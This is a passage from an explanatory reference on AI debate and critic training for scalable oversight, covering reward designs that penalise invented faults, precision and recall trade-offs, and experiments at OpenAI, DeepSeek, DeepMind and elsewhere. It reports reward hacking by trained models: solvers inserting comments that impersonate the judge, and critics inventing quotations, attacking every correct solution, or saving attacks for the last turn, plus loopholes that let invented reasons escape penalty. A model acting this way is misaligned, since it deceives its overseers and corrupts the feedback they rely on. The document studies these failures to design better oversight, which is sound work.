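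Repeating the judgement only when Alice loses takes far fewer judgements. After each ruling against her, four more people could judge the same subclaim, and the majority of the five would decide. An honest Alice would face about three wrong rulings in 293 runs, so this would add about 12 judgements on average. Her chance of failing would fall from 95% to about 0.2%, while the chance of catching a false answer would stay at about 99%.

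Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, studied the equivalent mathematical problem of deciding whether any of *n* items is positive when each reading may be wrong. To reach an error probability *δ* with readings that are wrong with probability *p*, they found that about

n log(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log((1 − p)/p)]

readings are both sufficient and necessary on average. For 293 rulings with 1% error and *δ* = 1%, this gives about 300, close to the total for asking again only after a loss. The formula is exact only in the limit as *δ* approaches zero.

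Both remedies assume that errors are independent. If five people share the same misconception, the majority will be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions as well as asking several people, which would help when the wording causes the mistake. AI judges may need these precautions even more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% of questions correctly after debate in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 79% correctly. Those questions were probably harder than a final subclaim would be, but both error rates are far above 1%.

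If Alice knows about a consistent error, she can adapt to it. Suppose 70 papers support the assumption, but people always wrongly reject one of them. Alice can report 69, which still keeps the sensitivity at 3.5, below the limit of 4, and win every run. She would be predicting the judge's answer instead of giving the true one, but her conclusion would still be correct. With only 66 supportive papers, the same adjustment would put her over the limit.

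Consistent errors become more dangerous if Alice can use them to support a false answer. She decides how to split each claim, so she can look for subclaims on which people are wrong in her favour. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that debaters may lead judges to questions they rarely meet elsewhere. People who are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of these.

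The post proposes a rule that lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of questions. Bob chooses these questions in advance, perhaps by leaving the choice to a frozen copy of himself. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win exactly when her argument survives errors in the answers to any fraction ε of the questions. In effect, Bob can make a limited number of false denials, and Alice has to support her arguments well enough to withstand them.

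A commenter objected that the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions, so Bob could overwrite all the relevant ones and defeat a true claim. Measuring ε against only the questions that arise in debates would prevent this, but developers would then need to know how often people are wrong about those questions. They could estimate this by giving a random sample of the final subclaims to teams of experts with more time, though this would miss any errors the experts share.

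Wrong rulings can also slow training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems on which debaters make at most *m* mistakes while learning from a reliable judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, their mistakes can grow in proportion to *m* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels rather than a judge's verdicts, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms.

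In one of their examples, the judge accepts a true answer only if a debater finds the single convincing argument among 4*m* possibilities. A wrong verdict on that argument makes the whole search look like a failure. Random checks could have the same weakness. A dishonest Alice may reach a false final subclaim in only one of 64 runs, and if the judge rules wrongly on that run, training rewards her for all 64.

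## Training critics to lose reward for invented faults

Random checks prevent false accusations by not letting the second debater make any. A developer can instead keep a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer, and reduce its reward when it reports a fault that does not exist.

Two numbers describe a critic's performance. Precision is the share of the faults it names that are real, and recall is the share of the real faults that it names. Suppose a program has four bugs and a critic names five faults, three of them real. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A critic that names one real bug and nothing else has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 25%. (The worked numbers in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

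*EnGRICH* (2026) combines the two in a single score. It matches each claim in a critique with at most one item on a checklist drawn from human feedback, and calculates

F1 = 2M/(a + h),

where *M* is the total strength of the matches, *a* the number of claims and *h* the number of items on the checklist. If each match counts as 1, the first critic scores 0.67 and the second 0.40.

A critic invents a fault when it reports one that does not exist, such as a division by zero that the program has already ruled out. A trivial fault, such as a misspelled comment, is real but makes no difference. Checking only whether a fault is real will reward trivial ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore tells its AI checker of mathematical solutions to quote the exact text, explain why it fails, and state which necessary part of the solution the error defeats. The checker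 must not report a fault that affects only optional commentary.

### Critics at OpenAI

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. The critic had to name a fault even in a perfect summary and was not penalized for inventing one. The same model learned to judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, which gave a score for sorting critiques afterwards.

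Reviewers who saw the AI's critiques might have accepted invented faults. To test this, some writers planted a hard-to-spot flaw in their own summaries. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the AI's help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers' critiques. Recall therefore rose with almost no loss of precision. However, the reviewers chose which AI critiques to keep, so these figures do not measure the critic alone.

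Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and recorded each one. They then rated critiques of the code from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the critique caught the inserted bug and whether it contained at least one "nitpick" or at least one "fake problem", each rated separately. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rating and used its predictions to reward CriticGPT. Inventing a bug therefore reduced CriticGPT's reward only by as much as it lowered the predicted overall rating.

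This training made CriticGPT more precise, but on bugs that had occurred naturally it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to caution and partly to a smaller training budget. To recover some recall, they generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

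Suppose a critique of two passages scores 1.0, a critique of five passages scores 0.4, and each passage adds λ to the score. The shorter critique ranks higher when λ = 0.1 (1.2 to 0.9), but the longer one ranks higher when λ = 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). With a higher λ, CriticGPT caught more bugs but also produced more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best for training, and considered the rate of invented bugs still quite high. Contractors working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number.

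A later team at OpenAI put a price on each mistake. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want a code reviewer to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Suppose leaving a real bug unfixed counts as a loss of 10, checking a comment as a loss of 1, and a false alarm as a further loss of 4. The reviewer should then comment if it is more than 36% sure. If fixing a stylistic flaw avoids a loss of only 1, a comment on it is not worth making even when the reviewer is certain. Counting the reader's time as a loss therefore discourages comments about trivial faults as well as invented ones.

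Trębacz and colleagues prioritize precision in the code reviewer that people use, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The researchers accept more false alarms from the automated checks that train code-writing models, where catching mistakes matters more. Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to precision, since developers can ignore real bugs or accept invented ones.

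### A second check on named faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added a separate penalty for invented faults. They trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its faults and score it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians supplied the correct scores for training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls the method debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

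At first, the verifier's reward was

R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* the mathematicians' score. R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. With this reward, a verifier that gave a bad proof the right score earned full marks even if it had invented every fault on its list.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. It checks whether each named fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

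R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. The table applies the published grading instructions to a proof with a fatal flaw, assuming that the verifier uses the right format and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Verifier's response | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only real faults, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
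| Names only invented faults, scores it 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names real and invented faults, scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names no faults, scores it 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names no faults, scores it 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that finds no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. So only R_score penalises a verifier that misses a fatal flaw and calls the proof perfect.

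The instructions also leave two loopholes. Once an analysis contains one real fault and one invented fault, its rating stays at 0.5 no matter how many more invented faults it includes. And a verifier that detects that a proof is wrong, but is less than 50% confident about where the fault is, can earn more reward by scoring the proof 0 and naming no fault. This is the honest response to an obfuscated argument, but it gives the judge no specific fault to check.

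After training with the new reward, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, and the verifier predicted the mathematicians' scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned the quality ratings, and its feedback was also part of the training reward. Some of the gain could therefore come from analyses that merely look better to the meta-verifier.

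Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess them, with the reward

R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z rewards the model's assessment of its own proof, using the same product of R_score and R_meta. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if it claims that the proof is perfect.

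The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. These results come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the second check contributed.

### How a penalty can teach a critic to say nothing

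Suppose a critic earns *a* for each real fault it names, loses *b* for each invented one, and earns nothing for silence. It gains from naming a fault when the chance that the fault is real exceeds

b/(a + b).

This is the earlier threshold for a challenge when the debater would otherwise have no chance of winning. Suppose the critic suspects five faults, with chances of 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of being real. The table shows which faults the critic names and the average results, with recall measured only over these five.

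| Reward for a real fault | Penalty for an invented one | Chance needed | Faults named | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 2 | 88% | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 55% | 100% |

If the critic is penalized for invented faults but not rewarded for real ones, it stays silent even about a fault it is 95% sure of. To make it name every fault whose chance of being real is at least *t*, the developer needs to reward each real fault with at least b(1 − t)/t, where b is the penalty for an invented one. For *t* = 25%, the reward must be at least three times the penalty.

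Silence is a greater danger early in training. If a new critic gains one point for a correct claim and loses one for a false claim, and only one in five of its claims is right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per claim. Training then teaches it to stop making claims before it has learned to make better ones, and once it stops, it gets no further feedback on what a real fault looks like. The developer could start with a reward more than four times the penalty and reduce it as the critic's precision improves.

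A penalty for missing a known fault has the same effect as a larger reward for finding it. CriticGPT's training used planted faults for this, and DeepSeek's R_score serves the same purpose without anyone having to list the faults. A verifier unsure whether a proof is perfect or has a fatal flaw gains from reporting the flaw if its chance is above 50%, with or without the second check. For a minor flaw, the check makes the verifier more cautious by raising this threshold to 67%, because a verifier that misses the flaw still earns half the reward.

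The mix of training examples matters too. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs for training a verifier, many of which contained errors. A verifier trained only on these might learn to reject everything, so the researchers added about 1,200 proofs that AI models had repaired using the experts' corrections.

Rewarding critics for real faults also encourages padding. A critic could list one bug three times or fill its critique with trivial points. *Sphinx* (2026), which trains models to review code changes against a checklist, reduces the reward for long reviews because they are more likely to satisfy checklist items.

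*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewards a model that compares two answers for giving the same reasons as people. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or the model gives no reasons. At each reason that matches a human one, the method calculates the fraction of the model's reasons so far that match. It then adds these fractions and divides by the number of human reasons. If people gave four reasons and the model gives two of them, the reward is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding an invented reason at the start of the list cuts this to 0.29, but adding it at the end leaves it at 0.5, so the model can invent reasons without losing reward if it puts them last. The F1 score would fall from 0.67 to 0.57 wherever the invented reason appeared.

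### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues measured how often AI models reject a bad proof without correctly explaining what is wrong with it. They collected 888 AI-written proofs, and experts marked which errors were fatal and which a small correction would fix. Another model then compared each AI verifier's analysis with the experts'.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but rejected only 55.1% with an acceptable explanation. About a quarter of its correct rejections lacked one. Across the 11 models and settings tested, requiring an acceptable explanation lowered the success rate on invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some of the unacceptable explanations missed the important error instead of inventing one, so the gap does not directly measure invented faults.

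Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, rewarding it for matching the experts' analysis. It reads each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if it judges it valid every time. On held-out proofs it scored 82.1, well above GPT-5.5, but this score counts only verdicts, so it does not show that the verifier invents fewer faults. Requiring eight acceptances also makes invented faults more harmful, since a single one can cause the verifier to reject a valid proof, as with repeated random checks.

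Another approach is to reward a critique for its effect on the answer. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) asks a model to revise its answer using the critique, and gives the critic extra reward if the revisions are better. This improved both answers and critiques. *ReCrit* (2026) gives its largest reward when a wrong answer becomes right and its largest penalty when a right answer becomes wrong. An answer that stays wrong gets only a small penalty, since the model may be unable to solve the problem. Both methods need a known correct answer, and both can still reward an invented fault if it prompts the model to start again and get the answer right.

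### Who checks the checker

The meta-verifier can be wrong too, and a third model could check it, then a fourth. Shao and colleagues stop at the meta-verifier, which they train on mathematicians' ratings. They argue that checking a named fault is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. Saunders and colleagues had made the same point about bugs in code.

The argument works best when the critic supplies evidence. If the critic says an inequality fails at *n* = 4, the checker only has to substitute 4. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires such evidence and counts a critique as valid only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. But if the critic says that a step lacks justification, the checker may have to prove the step to find out whether the gap matters. It is also harder to judge whether a fault matters than whether it exists.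 In the CriticGPT study, contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

Kong and colleagues found that their second model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but it had the experts' own analysis of each proof to compare against. A model checking critiques of new proofs would not have that analysis. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that in programming, checking a review comment can be harder than checking the code, since a developer can run tests on code but not on a comment. People's reactions often can't replace those tests, because more than half of the code changes that an AI had reviewed received no human activity afterwards.

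*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a reported bug is real. The system makes one edit that repairs the alleged bug and another that changes something unrelated. If the critique is right, it should stop applying after the repair and still apply after the unrelated edit. In matched pairs of faulty and repaired code, the system identified the faulty version 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar projects, it scored 0.760, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues use the method to filter critiques, without changing the critic. At this accuracy, a critic trained to pass the filter could probably learn which invented bugs get through.

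The accuracy the checker needs depends on the sizes of the reward and penalty. By the threshold above, an invented fault earns the critic reward on average if the checker would uphold it more than 50% of the time when the reward and penalty are equal, or more than 25% of the time when the developer triples the reward to keep the critic from staying silent. The checker's error rate must stay below this limit even on the kinds of invented fault that fool it most often, because training will steer the critic towards them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of automatically checked rewards, finds that a checker's errors become part of the trained model's behaviour.

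Checking named faults is also easier partly because the checker doesn't have to find faults that nobody named. *ScalePRM* (2025) has its second model look for missed errors as well as false alarms, which makes that model's job nearly as hard as the first model's. DeepSeek relies on R_score to deal with missed errors, and R_score needs a correct score for every proof. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with automatic scoring. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. Quality checks showed these scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

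This method can still penalize a verifier for finding a real fault that earlier analyses missed. Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of spotting a subtle fatal flaw. Sixteen independent analyses would all miss it 44% of the time, and in those cases the proof would receive a 1. A later verifier that found the flaw and scored the proof 0 would earn no reward, even if the meta-verifier confirmed that the flaw was real.

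## Testing the rules on trained debaters

A rule that deters false challenges in theory may fail once debaters have trained under it, because training rewards any tactic that wins. A developer therefore has to test the rules on debaters that have learned to win under them. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of success because it can rise even when a rule suppresses the challenges that catch wrong answers.

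### A test procedure

The following procedure borrows from several experiments, though none of those described below followed all of it:

1. Choose questions with known answers. Collect right and wrong answers to each, and mark the errors in the wrong ones.
2. Give the true side to each role in turn. If one debater solves and the other criticises, the critic should review right answers as well as wrong ones. If both propose answers, they should swap sides.
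3. Record how often debaters challenge true claims, how often they challenge false ones, and how often the judge upholds each kind of challenge. Also record how often the honest debater wins in each role and how much time the judge spends.
4. Switch off one rule at a time and repeat the debates on the same questions.
5. Train debaters to win under each version of the rules, then repeat the measurements on new questions.

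The questions should be hard enough that debaters sometimes get them wrong. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, mainly used questions that its debater solved no more than 60% of the time. The answer key should also be accurate, because a mistake in it makes a valid challenge count as false. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several datasets after finding many wrong labels in them.

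Some false challenges are honest mistakes. To estimate how many are deliberate, a developer can ask a separate copy of the critic, which gains nothing from either answer, whether each challenged claim is true. If the copy usually accepts claims that the debating critic challenges, the critic is probably challenging them to gain an advantage. A challenge to a false claim should count as valid only if it identifies a real error, for the same reason that critic precision matters.

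Steps 4 and 5 test different things because an untrained model can respond to a penalty only if its instructions mention it, whereas training lets the penalty affect the model through its reward. Some rules also need testing together. For example, a heavier penalty changes what the judge should infer from a debater's silence, so the developer should vary the penalty and the judge's instructions separately and together.

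Small tests will miss important changes. A developer needs to test each version of the rules on about 290 false claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share that receive a valid challenge, at the usual 5% significance level.

A steady win rate doesn't show that training has finished, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace. Brown-Cohen and Kenton checked for this by matching each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both debaters seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through.

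### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented. They describe a critic reviewing 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, before and after the developer adds a penalty for failed challenges. The judge accepts any answer that the critic does not challenge.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers challenged | 420 of 700 (60%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| False challenges upheld | 105 of 420 (25%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
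| Wrong answers challenged | 270 of 300 (90%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Valid challenges upheld | 216 of 270 (80%) | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| Honest solver wins | 85% | 97% |
| Honest critic wins | 72% | 51% |
| Challenges for the judge to settle | 690 | 250 |
| Judge's accuracy | 81.1% | 83.2% |

With the penalty, accuracy rises by about two percentage points and the judge has far less to do, but the judge also accepts 147 wrong answers instead of 84. Accuracy rises only because the judge rejects 84 fewer right answers, and right answers are more common in this test. If the judge behaved the same way on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the penalty would lower accuracy from 78.5% to 74%.

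The rows for valid challenges show that the critic has stopped reporting many of the errors it used to report, which suggests that the penalty is too heavy. The judge is not the problem, because it upholds a slightly larger share of valid challenges than before. A developer who plans to use the accepted answers should probably reject this version, because the share of them that are wrong has risen from 12% to 18%.

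### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Earlier studies mostly tested whether debate helped a judge, often with debaters not trained for it. As Brown-Cohen and Kenton recount, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had mixed results when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. But judges did about as well when neither side had seen the other's arguments, so refutation may have contributed little.

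In a 2026 experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team tested whether debate produces a better solver. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. It gave eight verdicts on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

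The solver's best accuracy on problems held out from training was:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain from debate is only about two points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and fell without one, because a developer could not tell when to stop training on tasks with no known answers.

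Without a critic, accuracy fell because the solver learned to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. The solver began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

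With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits, but the critic learned some of its own. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because its reward still came from defeating them.

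False critiques were worse when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply gave no advantage.

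Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe these false critiques but do not report how often they occurred. The critic lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but not for inventing a fault. To track judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. In the invented table, this coefficient rises slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58, even though the critic reports fewer real errors. A stable coefficient therefore does not show that the critic is behaving well.

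A side experiment came closer to rewarding honest criticism. The researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using the known answers. When they rewarded the critic when its own verdict was correct, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The model could therefore recognise many correct solutions, which makes it more likely that some of its attacks on them were spurious. The critic improved slowly when they rewarded it only if the judge reached the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. This slow progress suggests that penalising false critiques may not be enough to teach a critic to persuade a weak judge of the truth.

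### A critic that attacked every solution

In a July 2026 experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss as concurrent work, false criticism came to dominate more completely. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from the MATH dataset, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They tested one version of the debate that ended after a critique and another in which the solver then replied and the critic spoke last.

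The solver became more accurate on held-out problems in both versions. It did better than a solver trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but worse than one trained on the correct answers. With Qwen itself as the judge, the methods did not clearly differ, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start. These results came from a single random seed.

In the longer debates, Llama's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions more often. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It sometimes agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

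The solver could still improve because training compared several of its attempts at the same problem. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Right solutions then earn five times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training favours them. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, the solver learns nothing.

This experiment measured the damage from false critiques more directly than the DeepMind one, by tracking how often the judge rejected correct solutions. It did not count or penalise the false critiques themselves. The researchers suggested, but had not yet tested, a large penalty when the solver can show that a critique is false, and simultaneous final statements so that the critic doesn't get the last word.

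Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the Qwen model had already nearly mastered the MATH problems and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). A critic with few wrong solutions to criticise would gain more from learning to attack correct ones. Harder problems may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments, along with DeepMind's limit on the length of critiques.

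### Fixed and optimised critics

Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs to improve at all. For each question, its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated training, without training any models, by favouring the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B.

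The method, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* items at random and keeps the one with the highest score. With *N* items ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the item at rank *k* is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For *N* = 50, the best solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* = 1 and an 18% chance when *n* = 10. The researchers could therefore put more pressure on the solver, the critic or both without generating new text.

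The experiment used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge liked best made the solver less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. But choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks, so optimising the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both.

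The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. In a comment on the post, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming tasks when the solver could reply.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached a different conclusion based on preliminary training runs, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because real training gives the solver many more chances to discover what a fixed critic misses. Best-of-*n* can only choose among solutions the model already produces, so it cannot show what a solver would learn over thousands of debates.

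Arcadia Alignment did not measure or penalise false critiques. Its instructions forbade the critic from conceding, so it had to argue against even the correct solutions. When the solution is correct, choosing the most effective critique means choosing the most convincing false one.

Even a critique that leads to the right verdict can contain a false claim. One program in the experiment had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network, and its formula was wrong. In the strongest critique, the critic tested the formula on three points in a row, starting from the middle, and claimed that it gives 6 when the right answer is 4. The judge then put the program's chance of being correct at zero. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four moves on average. Arcadia Alignment presents this critique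 as a successful counterexample, and a test based only on verdicts would also count it as a success.

### When debate helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a judge decide whether a solver's answer was correct. The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with the solver's own defence, or a debate between the solver and a critic. The critic could agree with the solver. They did not train the debaters. They reported results on programming and logic puzzles in May and added mathematics in June.

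They scored the judge by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Solver's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
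| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight cases because they compare it with the solver's defence. Compared with the answer alone, debate clearly helps in only four. In mathematics, the solver's defence made every judge worse, so part of debate's apparent benefit there comes from a poor baseline.

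Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges that did not benefit tended to summarise the critic's argument instead. Letting the debaters exchange replies after the first critique added almost nothing.

#### Why they used macro-F1

Most of the solvers' answers were right, so a judge can score well on accuracy by approving everything. On the logic puzzles, for example, a judge that always agreed with Opus would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Judges also tended to agree with a solver that defended its answer.

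Macro-F1 avoids this by averaging two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, each of which combines precision and recall. A judge that never rejects an answer gets zero on the score for wrong answers.

A commenter objected that judges can also raise their macro-F1 by giving a more even mix of verdicts, which could favour debate. Elasky and colleagues checked this on programming with the larger Qwen models. Random judges that accepted answers as often as the real ones did would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 after the solver's defence, a difference of about one point, which cannot explain the observed gain of 14 points.

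They also used Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is zero for any judge that guesses at random. The five gains remained significant on this measure. In the invented table, J falls from 0.57 to 0.48 when the developer adds the penalty, while macro-F1 falls only from 0.78 to 0.77. J therefore shows the decline more clearly than macro-F1, and accuracy does not show it.

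#### What the critics got wrong

Elasky and colleagues found that most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong answers rather than invented objections, especially on the logic puzzles. In the three pairings that benefited from debate in the May results, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and did not much change how often they rejected right ones. The debaters received no training rewards, so there was no penalty for false critiques.

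A critic trained to win could exploit these judges. On programming, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely deferring to the critic, although the questions that critics got wrong may also have been harder. The untrained critics mostly erred by agreeing too readily, whereas the July experiment's trained critic attacked everything, so results from untrained debaters are a poor guide to how often trained ones will make false challenges.

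### The missing comparison

Neither these four experiments nor Guan and Hou's experiment with small models compared the same protocol with and without a penalty for false critiques. DeepMind's side experiment rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the truth, but it kept the solver fixed, so it does not show how such a reward would affect a solver in training. It therefore remains untested in debate training whether penalties reduce false challenges without also suppressing valid ones.

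Comparing four versions of the rules at a small scale, with three training runs for each, would cost about $3,000. This estimate is based on the July experiment, where a run of 100 steps cost about $250. Larger models and longer debates would cost much more.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of how strongly a protocol rewards honesty. They run it twice, once with an AI model arguing for the true answer and once with the model arguing for a false one. The agent score difference is

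log p_true − log p_false,

where *p_true* is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p_false* is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive result means that the model does better by arguing for the truth.

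They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. To avoid infinite values, they used a different scoring rule, under which the difference equals 2(*p_true* − *p_false*), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge answered alone. When the judge could question a single adviser instead, the score was at most 0.37.

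The agent score difference would not reliably measure false challenges. If we treat the share of answers that the judge accepts in the invented table as the judge's probabilities, the logarithmic formula gives the solver a score difference of 1.11 before the developer adds the penalty and 0.68 after. This drop correctly reflects the solver's weaker incentive to be honest, but it doesn't show that false challenges have fallen from 60% to 10%. If the judge dismissed every false challenge, a critic could also challenge every right answer without changing the score difference.

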